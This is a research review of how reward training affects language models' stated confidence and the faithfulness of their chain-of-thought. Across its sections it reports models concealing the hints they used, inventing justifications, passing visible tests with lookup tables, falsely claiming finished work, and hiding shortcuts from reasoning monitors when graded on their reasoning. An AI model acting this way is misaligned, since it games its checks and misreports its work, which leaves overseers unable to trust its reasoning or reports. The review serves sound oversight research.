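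To find the accuracy direction, Miao and Ungar had the model only answer questions and fitted a probe to predict how often it was right over 50 attempts. To find the confidence direction, they asked the model how confident it was that it could answer a question, without letting it answer. They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy but does not use this when it states its confidence as a number.

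They also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations of low-confidence replies from those of high-confidence replies. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the confidence the models stated, so it helps to produce the stated number. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 18 per cent with the strongest subtraction, 45 per cent with no change and 86 per cent with the strongest addition.

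How researchers ask for a confidence rating also seems to matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions computed by this subtraction method for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (similarity up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed (as low as −0.63) when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. The forecaster always does both in one reply.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular directions can also give the same readings. If two features of the activations always rise and fall together, and one probe reads each feature, the probes will always agree. In the forecaster, the stated probability ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, so it cannot have been cut off from information about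 accuracy.

Another explanation is that the stated number reflects a decision to give an answer. Xi and colleagues cite Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right. If so, "93 per cent" may mean that the model has committed to an answer, and rescaling the number would not make it a measure of the evidence.

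### Teaching the model to state the reading

Miao and Ungar correct the model's stated confidence while the model is running. They read its accuracy signal, then add or subtract the confidence direction until the stated confidence matches that signal. They report that this improves calibration four- to sevenfold, but the method requires access to the activations every time someone uses the model. Xi and colleagues use the probe only during training, to teach the model to state the probe's reading on its own.

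The researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's activations on 10,000 quiz questions, taken after the reasoning and just before the answer. The model then answered 15,000 questions 20 times each, and the probe scored the responses. To make training examples, the researchers replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and next to the answer. In one case, the model had said with 85 per cent confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The right answer is Glasgow. The training example kept the wrong answer and changed only the confidence, to the probe's score of 66 per cent.

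The researchers then used another model to reject responses whose wording did not match the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35 per cent. They fine-tuned the pre-trained version of the forecasting model to imitate 10,000 of the remaining responses. The table gives calibration errors for Qwen3-14B.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | Three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
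| Model trained on unchanged numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Model trained on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Model trained on the probe's reading | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Model trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 |

The improvement came from the new numbers, since the same training with the old numbers hardly helped. The probe's readings were also better training targets than measured accuracy (the share of the 20 attempts that were right), which is surprising because measured accuracy is the better estimate of how often the model succeeds. With ten attempts per question, measured accuracy had a typical error of about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the probe.

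Xi and colleagues suggest that the model's activations do not reflect all of the variation in measured accuracy. A model can memorise the unreflected part for its training questions but cannot predict it for new ones. The probe's readings come from the activations, so the model can learn them from what it already represents. Consistent with this, models trained on the readings matched their training targets with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for models trained on measured accuracy. If this explanation is right, a self-report is easier to teach when it describes something the model already represents.

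The researchers also tried ConfTuner, which applies the Brier loss to the final number only. It calibrated the model almost as well as training on the probe's readings did, with an error of 0.125 on the other three sets, and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But it made the model contradict itself. About a fifth of its responses also stated a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28 per cent of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points. In a typical case, the model put its confidence at around 60 per cent while reasoning and then stated 20. Among responses that stated both numbers, the original model contradicted itself this way in 0.5 per cent, and the model trained on the probe's readings in 0.1 per cent. Training the final number on correctness made it more accurate but didn't change the confidence the model stated in its reasoning.

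A model trained on the probe also reproduces the probe's errors. In a separate run on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B sometimes gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. The probe gave these answers an average 67 per cent probability of being correct, and the trained model stated 69 per cent. The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Among different answers to the same question, its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones was only 0.65. On mathematics problems, it ranked right answers above wrong ones well (0.86), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.40.

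### Whether the probe stays valid

Xi and colleagues never applied the probe to the trained model. They compared its stated numbers with correctness and with the probe's readings of the original model. Their results show that the stated numbers improved, but not whether they match what the trained model now represents. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a probe fitted to the old activations may be inaccurate on the new ones.

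Their design does avoid a more serious problem. The probe scored a fixed set of responses before training began, so the model could not improve its score by changing its activations. If developers instead rewarded a model whenever its stated number matched a live probe reading, the model could earn the reward by shifting its activations until the probe read 90 per cent each time it said 90. The report and the reading would then agree, but neither would have to be accurate.

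Researchers could check a probe after training by fitting a new one to the trained model and comparing its readings on fresh questions with the old probe's readings and the model's stated numbers. Sarfati and colleagues say it is an open question whether training a model to state its internal estimate would sharpen that estimate or degrade it.

### Whether correctness training caused the gap

None of these studies measures both the internal estimate and the stated confidence of one model before and after training for correctness alone. Sarfati and colleagues examined the forecaster only after training. In a mathematics experiment, they fitted probes to Qwen3-8B with and without further training. However, that training rewarded calibration as well as correctness, and they asked only the trained version to state its confidence.

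Other evidence suggests that the gap can arise without forecasting training. Sarfati and colleagues found larger gaps in two general-purpose models that had not been trained to forecast. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the calibration error was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for a probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, the errors were 0.255 and 0.102. These models may have had other kinds of correctness training. But Miao and Ungar found separate accuracy and confidence directions in models that had only been pre-trained, so part of the gap may arise before any training that rewards correct answers.

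Chandak and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same forecasting questions with different rewards, and scored the stated probabilities using a version of the Brier score in which always stating zero earns zero. The copy trained on correctness alone scored below zero. A model that is right 37 per cent of the time but always states 93 per cent would score about −0.18. The copy trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. The copy trained on both had the highest accuracy, and its Brier score was as good as that of the copy trained on the Brier score alone.

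In this experiment, a reward for correctness alone produced worse stated probabilities than a reward that also scored those probabilities. The experiment does not show that correctness training made previously accurate reports worse, and without a probe, it cannot show whether the model's internal estimate also got worse.

Training on outcomes can also improve calibration. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter forecaster that matched or surpassed the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and became much better calibrated. A model can answer a yes-or-no question about the future with a probability. If the reward is then a proper scoring rule, as in related work that Chandak and colleagues describe, training the model to answer well also trains it to state accurate probabilities.

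## Written reasoning under rewards for correct answers

People tend to read the chain of thought that a model writes before answering as an account of how it reached its answer. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the answer, but it also changes the reasoning, because it makes every token of a successful response more likely, including those in the reasoning.

Rewarding correct answers reinforces any reasoning that comes before them, whether or not it helped produce them. Suppose a model has to add two long numbers. If it works through the digits and this leads to the right total, training reinforces steps that helped. If it would have given the right total without any working, training reinforces whatever it wrote before the answer. If it copied the total from a note in the prompt, training reinforces the copying along with the text before it, even if that text misleads readers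 by describing a calculation that had no effect on the answer.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published tests of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, and another was fake metadata that contained the answer. In a third, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use it. Some hints gave wrong answers. When a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

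Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude did so 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was much longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

The researchers expected that training a model on harder problems would make it rely more on its reasoning, and so mention the hints it used more often. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The share of used hints that the model mentioned rose at first, by 63 per cent of its starting value on one test and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 20 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.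 The training made the model's reasoning more faithful, but the model still left out most of the hints it used.

In another experiment, the researchers gave wrong hints and rewarded the models for choosing the hinted answers, so the grader made what Friedl and colleagues call learnable mistakes. The models learned to choose the hinted answer in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint marks fish as the answer to a question about what increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument for fish. Training clearly taught the models to use the hints, but how much it caused them to leave the hints out of their reasoning is less clear, because models left out most hints even without such training.

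*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint, since this assumes that a network's computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related point by comparing the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. Nobody writes down everything that influences a decision, so the objection is a good one when the reasoning only leaves something out. It is weaker for the argument for fish, which gives a false reason for the answer.

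### Copying the hint instead of doing the sum

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put a shortcut into the training questions. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt also gave a number that "a Stanford professor guessed", and this number was correct 75 per cent of the time. The model earned one point for a correct answer.

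A model that always copies the professor earns an average of 0.75 points per question. If it ignores him, its average equals the fraction of problems it solves itself, so copying earns more points for any model that would solve fewer than three quarters of them.

Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75 per cent. When the professor was wrong, the model followed him more often as training went on, but its reasoning rarely contained his number.

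A model might also mention the hinted number without using what it wrote. To test this, the researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning, for example by doubling it or reversing its sign, and measured how much each change shifted the model's answer. During ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the number in the prompt than on the number in the reasoning.

The researchers found a similar problem when they trained larger Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, to repair computer programs. Each prompt contained a faulty program and some tests, and the reward depended on passing those tests. A model could repair the program, or it could write a lookup table that returns the expected output for each input in the visible tests. In one example, the program had to check whether a small grid of characters appeared inside a larger one. The prompt showed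 eight tests and told the model not to use a lookup table, but the trained models used one.

The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests stayed at about 0.32 and lookup tables became more common. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the table. In the grid example, the reasoning covered general faults in the program without mentioning the test inputs. Someone who saw only the visible tests and the reasoning would have thought the model had repaired the program.

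### Measuring whether the answer goes through the reasoning

Jia and colleagues define faithful reasoning by how information flows from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A. They require three properties:

- The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, so that the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
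- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a prompt includes a professor's number, and the model writes a made-up calculation that ends in that number. The calculation is sufficient for reaching the answer, because anyone can read the answer from it, but it is not necessary if the model would have copied the number from the prompt anyway.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers had a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. For the other two properties, they calculated how strongly the model's answer responds to a small change in each token. If gₜ is this sensitivity for token t, the prompt's share of the total is

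Σₜ∈P gₜ / Σₜ gₜ

where the lower sum covers the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The share for the reasoning has the same form. If the sensitivities add up to 6 for the prompt, 3 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer, the prompt's share is 0.6 and the reasoning's share is 0.3. A high share for the prompt suggests that information is bypassing the reasoning, although a model may also look back at the question for innocent reasons.

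The researchers checked these measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, compared with 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on both the uncertainty and sensitivity measures. Another measure of necessity, which blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records how much its answer probabilities change, ranked the two models in the wrong order. The check is weak because, with only two models, a meaningless measure would have a 50 per cent chance of ranking them correctly.

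### Shortcuts made visible but not removed

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. When copying earns a reward, ordinary training can strengthen the answer's direct attention to the prompt. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of weakening this effect, all of which change only how training adjusts the weights and leave the model's responses and rewards unchanged.

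| Method | Change to the weight update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens cannot attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They can attend to the prompt, but no learning signal passes back along that path |
| CoT gradient | Only the computation at the reasoning tokens contributes directly to the change in weights |
| FACT | The model learns while a small disturbance, chosen to do the most damage, distorts its representation of the prompt |

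In the arithmetic task, all four methods made the model mention the professor's number much more often. CoT gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the professor was wrong, so the model relied on him less.

In code repair, the update mask, CoT gradient and FACT made lookup tables appear in the reasoning far more often, so someone who read the reasoning could see the cheating. The gradient mask did not help. None of the methods stopped the models from writing the tables, and performance on the hidden tests remained poor.

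The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, and added wrong hints only when they tested it. Models given ordinary training and models trained with CoT gradient followed these hints about equally often, and were equally accurate without them. Under ordinary training, however, the model became less and less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT gradient, about 90 per cent of the responses that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly.

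This result is more direct evidence that correctness training can make reasoning less faithful, because the researchers tracked the same model throughout training and did not reward it for using hints. It contrasts with the early improvement in Claude, but the two experiments used different models and questions, so they do not show which result is more typical.

### Reasoning that has no effect on the answer

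Reasoning can be uninformative even when there is no hint to hide. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry problems, puzzles and operations on matrices. They cut the model's reasoning off after each token k, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had originally given. The causal importance of a chain with T tokens is

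(1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 0 if the probability never changes. If it is 10 per cent for the first half of the reasoning and 90 per cent from then on, the score is about 0.18 using natural logarithms.

A second score measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times.

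Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason, much as the larger forecaster's was. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

If the reasoning has no effect on the answer, a model should learn just as well without it. The researchers tested this by training other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an average advantage of 18 percentage points. The reasoning on the low-scoring tasks therefore contributed little to the answers, and a reader who took it for the model's method would be misled even though there was no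 hidden shortcut.

The model may have failed to use written steps on some tasks because it had never learned to write good ones. For eight low-scoring tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, with the final answers left out. They then trained it on correct answers as before. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent. So written steps could help on these tasks, but the reward for correct answers had not been enough for the model to discover them.

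Yu and colleagues also propose a reward that needs no expert examples. It adds either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer. Both versions improved the reasoning without a clear loss of accuracy, and rewarding one score generally raised the other too. A model could cheat on the sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetitions. A high causal importance score shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning text, which may still be vague or leave out important steps.

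### Rewarding reasoning that the evidence supports

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions about a passage. They call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it, so their measure does not show how the model reached its answer. On questions about news articles, the passage supported 67 per cent of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, but only 6 per cent of the model's chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences.

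Rewarding this model only for correct answers raised the share of supported answers to 74 per cent, but unsupported statements became more common in its reasoning. The reward had reinforced mistaken steps whenever they came before a correct answer.

Their method, FaithRL, also rewards individual sentences. If the final answer is wrong, the whole chain of reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, each sentence gets 1 if a checking model finds that the passage supports it and −1 if not. Penalties for repetition stop the model from collecting points with true but useless sentences. When the checking model finds an unsupported sentence, the model being trained tries again from the text before that sentence, so that training can compare the two continuations. With FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences in chains that led to correct answers fell from 21 to 7.5 per cent.

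Rewarding a model for reasoning sentences that the passage supports could make its reasoning more accurate but less revealing. If the model misreads the passage and writes the misreading down, the sentence is false but may faithfully show what the model took the passage to mean. The reward could correct the misreading or only teach the model not to write it down.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the same mistakes would affect other answers by having GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers to 41 per cent of these questions, compared with 53 per cent after training on correct answers alone and 66 per cent after training with FaithRL. FaithRL therefore seems to have corrected some misreadings and not merely hidden them. Training on correct answers alone also reduced errors on these questions, although it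 made the written reasoning worse.

### Reasoning that helps other versions of the model

Correctness training can also make reasoning more useful. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Its developers saved one after fine-tuning on examples, one after preference training and one after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Dalton had each version add numbers of two to six digits, a task where the intermediate results are known exactly. For instance, the first step in adding 47 and 38 is to write 5 and carry 1.

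Dalton had each version write out its reasoning, then gave that reasoning to the other versions and asked them for the answer. The three versions were about equally accurate when given the same reasoning, but all did better with reasoning from the version trained by reinforcement learning than with reasoning from either earlier version. Later training seems to have improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use reasoning it was given.

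The written steps also influenced the final version's own answers. Dalton blocked the model from attending to two steps, one that worked out a carry and one that used it. This changed the digit that depended on the carry more often than blocking two random steps did. Blocking only the step that used the carry had little more effect than blocking a random step, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the step before.

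Probes found the carries in the model's activations about as accurately before preference training as after reinforcement learning. But the probes may have detected information the model doesn't use, because Dalton's attempts to change a carry inside the model rarely produced the expected answer, and never did in one test on 64 pairs of problems.

The results are limited evidence about the effects of training on correct answers. Each stage of Olmo's training used different data, so the improvement may not come from the reward. When the final version reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly more than the first version's gain. Dalton also analysed only completed responses, which excluded cases where the final version never stopped writing. A model that receives another's reasoning may just copy an answer from it. Reasoning can also be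 useful without being faithful, and the additions contained no hint that the model could have concealed.

### What OpenAI found in larger training runs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for the reasoning that best helps the model earn rewards, so the reasoning should contain information the model uses. And if nobody penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, it has no incentive to hide anything.

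Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) by having another model read the reasoning and predict a fact about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25.

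Some of the tests used hints, as Anthropic's had. Others used mathematics and physics problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, so the researchers knew what the reasoning should contain. A third kind used impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating.

Guan and colleagues tracked the average monitorability score of two leading models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during training. The score rose considerably at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. It tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce monitorability at this scale, though they stress that they have only two runs. The finding applies to training that does not grade the reasoning itself. When they rewarded a smaller model for obscure reasoning, its score fell sharply.

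Scores also varied between tests, which the average does not show. During o3's training, they fell on hinted GPQA questions, which closely resemble the questions Anthropic used. The researchers think they fell because o3 came to reason less on these questions. A high score does not prove that reasoning is faithful, because a monitor can detect cheating even when the reasoning leaves out much of what the model did.

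Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar early rise in two small models, but its size depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the monitoring score rose by up to 0.17 when the models trained on following detailed instructions, 0.11 on mathematics and 0.06 on science. With mathematics, it then fell 0.04 from its early peak. Becoming more capable did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

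As scores rose, the answers tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the reasoning, so the early rise may not mean that the models had begun to rely more on their reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, since a model can repeat a hint in its reasoning and still take its answer straight from the prompt. In a separate test, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring scores for the 4-billion-parameter model but agreed less consistently for the smaller one.

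### When written steps are necessary

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in whether the prompt offers a shortcut and whether the model needs to write down intermediate steps to reach its answer.

| | Written steps unnecessary | Written steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut available | Simple hints and lookup tables: the reasoning often leaves out the shortcut | Hints that require computation: models hardly follow them |
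| No shortcut | Some matrix tasks and puzzles: the reasoning barely affects the answer | Geometry and, less clearly, long additions: the reasoning helps |

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning. In a later replication of work by Emmons and colleagues, Dhoot tested 11 models on simple hints and on complex hints that require computation. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but followed complex ones barely more often than chance. When a model has to decode a hint in its written reasoning, that reasoning will almost inevitably show that it used the hint.

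The same condition helps explain why monitors in OpenAI's tests detected most cheating on impossible coding tasks but missed many cases in which a model falsely claimed to have finished a job after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it beforehand.

Removing shortcuts from the training data does not guarantee faithful reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-7B on problems without hints made it less likely to mention hints when they appeared later. Training on harder problems does not guarantee faithful reasoning either. One model that Xiong and colleagues trained reached a monitoring score of 0.39 after easy problems but only 0.21 after hard ones, possibly because it solved too few of the hard problems to learn much.

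Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model's size. OpenAI notes that a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations. In OpenAI's tests, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model may therefore not need to write down steps that a smaller one must, even if both earn the same reward for the same answers.

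## A penalty applied by accident to a model's written reasoning

When the reward depends only on the answer, a model loses no reward by writing in its reasoning that it took a shortcut. But if a grader penalises shortcuts and can read the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the task properly, or by taking the shortcut without writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) say in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this was an accident.

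### Less talk of shortcuts, but more shortcuts

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common over the course of training, while terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

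A developer who counted only the words would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with their signs, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than the 61 per cent fall in the words, so the model may have described each shortcut in fewer words. It may also have stopped writing about shortcuts that it considered and rejected, in which case the penalty removed useful evidence even where the model did not cheat.

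These figures do not show whether the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts out of habit or to conceal them. Researchers could test this by telling the model that nobody will grade its reasoning and checking whether it mentions its shortcuts again.

### One run with the penalty and one without

The model could have come to talk less about shortcuts even without the penalty, since the model that Jia and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers also came to mention its hints less often. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

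The comparison makes the penalty the most likely cause in this run, but it can't show how large the effect would usually be. Training runs with the same set-up can end very differently, as they did when Harris and colleagues trained a model to judge sums. With only one run on each side, we can't estimate how much of the difference is due to chance, and the runs may differ in more than what the grader could see. The comparison also covers only what was written about shortcuts, so it is weak evidence on whether the penalty made taking shortcuts more common. Shortcuts might have spread as fast, or faster, without the penalty.

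Google's explanation fits earlier experiments. In 2025, OpenAI reported that leading reasoning models often stated plans to cheat, even writing "Let's hack". When researchers strongly supervised the reasoning itself, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

### When the two parts of the reward conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a framework in 2026 for predicting, before training starts, whether a reward will make a model's reasoning less informative. If z is the reasoning and y is the final output, they divide the reward into two parts:

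R(y, z) = R_output(y) + R_reasoning(z)

The first part depends only on the output, for example on whether a program passes its tests. To earn it, the model has to do the computation that leads to a good output, and on a hard task it does some of that computation in its reasoning. The second part depends only on the words of the reasoning, so it can change how the model writes without changing what the model has to compute.

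The researchers assume that models start with a strong tendency to write down their important steps in readable language. Whether training weakens this tendency depends on how the two parts of the reward are related.

| Relation | Condition | Example | Predicted effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model do computation that improves the output | A reward for sound steps in a derivation | It stays informative or becomes more so |
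| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
| In conflict | No text that scores well can describe the computation that the output reward requires | A penalty for mentioning a cheat that passes the tests | It becomes less informative |

In one of the researchers' two test tasks, a model had to work out a coin's final state after a sequence of flips. If the reward also penalises long reasoning, the model earns the most reward by abbreviating its steps. It might begin by writing "the coin now shows tails" and end up writing a row of single letters. It still needs the steps to get the right answer, but a reader can no longer tell that they are about a coin. The abbreviated reasoning may still be faithful, because the letters may match the model's process exactly. In Google's training run, by contrast,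 the reasoning left out something the model had done.

In the other task, models inserted a backdoor into computer code, and the researchers checked whether a reader could detect this from the reasoning. They classified each pair of rewards before training models on it. Some models learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and others by in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model sees its earlier attempts and their scores but its weights do not change. The predictions held in both tasks. The reasoning stopped revealing what the researchers were looking for when the rewards conflicted, but remained informative when they were aligned or orthogonal. Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder for the models to learn.

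Two tasks with purpose-built rewards are a limited test, and real rewards are harder to classify because the same penalty can conflict with the rest of the reward on one problem and be harmless on another. If a model can solve a coding problem properly, it can describe its solution openly and collect both parts of the reward, but if it can pass the tests only by cheating, describing its solution openly would lose it part of the reward. To classify a penalty correctly, developers need to know which shortcuts a task allows and what the model can do without them, and they often learn this only after training.

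The framework mainly covers reasoning that the model needs to reach its answer, and many shortcuts don't require such reasoning. A model that can write a lookup table straight from the visible tests can do so just as well without mentioning the table in its reasoning. A penalty should therefore remove mentions of that kind of shortcut more easily than mentions of one that takes several steps to plan.

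### Accidents without a clear effect

OpenAI has also accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear reduction in how much the reasoning revealed, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have caused.

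The Google DeepMind framework offers one explanation for the difference between the two companies' results. Models learn conflicting rewards slowly, so a weak or brief penalty might not change their reasoning. OpenAI likewise expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative. But "not enough pressure" could explain any negative result after the fact, unless someone measures the pressure.

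### Measuring what makes a trait spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more or less common. A trait is any property that some of a model's responses have and others lack, such as taking a shortcut without saying so. Until now, researchers have mostly argued about such causes without putting numbers on them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports that the method held up in experiments with several training procedures and models.

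*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain why a trait spreads through a population. For a language model, the population is the set of responses it might give. Let t measure the trait in a response, and let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average trait is then

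Δt̄ = Cov(w, t) + E(w Δt)

The covariance, Cov(w, t), is the selection term. It is positive when training raises the probability of responses with the trait relative to the rest. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same response. Transmission is zero for a property of the text, such as whether it mentions a shortcut, because training doesn't change what the same words say, but it may be nonzero for a property of the activations, because the same words can produce different activations once the weights have changed.

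An invented example shows how selection could produce the pattern in Google's run. At the start, 55 per cent of a model's responses are proper attempts, which succeed half the time and so earn 0.5 points on average. Another 40 per cent are shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning, and 5 per cent are silent shortcuts. Every shortcut passes the tests and earns 1 point. A grader deducts 0.5 points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, but has no other way to detect one. In this simplified version of training, each step raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to its reward.

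| Share of responses | At the start | After two steps, grader reads the reasoning | After two steps, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper attempts | 55% | 48% | 23% |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 40% | 35% | 68% |
| Silent shortcuts | 5% | 17% | 9% |
| Silent share of all shortcuts | 11% | 33% | 11% |

When the grader reads the reasoning, shortcuts become more common overall, but the model mentions fewer of them. When the reasoning is hidden from the grader, mentioned and silent shortcuts earn the same reward, so the silent share does not change. In this example, shortcuts reach 52 per cent of responses with the penalty and 77 per cent without it, but with the penalty almost twice as many responses contain a shortcut that someone reading the reasoning would not notice.

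We can also divide the selection term among the parts of the reward. In the first step with the penalty, the average reward is 0.525, and silent shortcuts rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent of responses. Of these 4.5 percentage points, 2.6 come from the reward for passing the tests and 1.9 from the penalty on the reasoning. We cannot use this division to predict exactly what would happen if developers removed the penalty, because removing it would also change the average reward.

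A more capable model would only partly change the result. If proper attempts always succeeded, shortcuts would fall from 45 to 21 per cent of responses after two steps with the penalty. A third of the remaining shortcuts would still be silent, because the penalty would still favour silent shortcuts over mentioned ones.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a model being trained on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers. The traits were features, patterns in the model's activations that a separate tool had identified. At the start, one feature was more active in rewarded responses, one was less active in them, and a third had no clear relation to the reward. The test ran for 20 training steps, with transmission switched off by keeping each response's trait score fixed. A feature's initial correlation with the reward indicated which direction selection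 moved it, but not how far it moved or what course it took.

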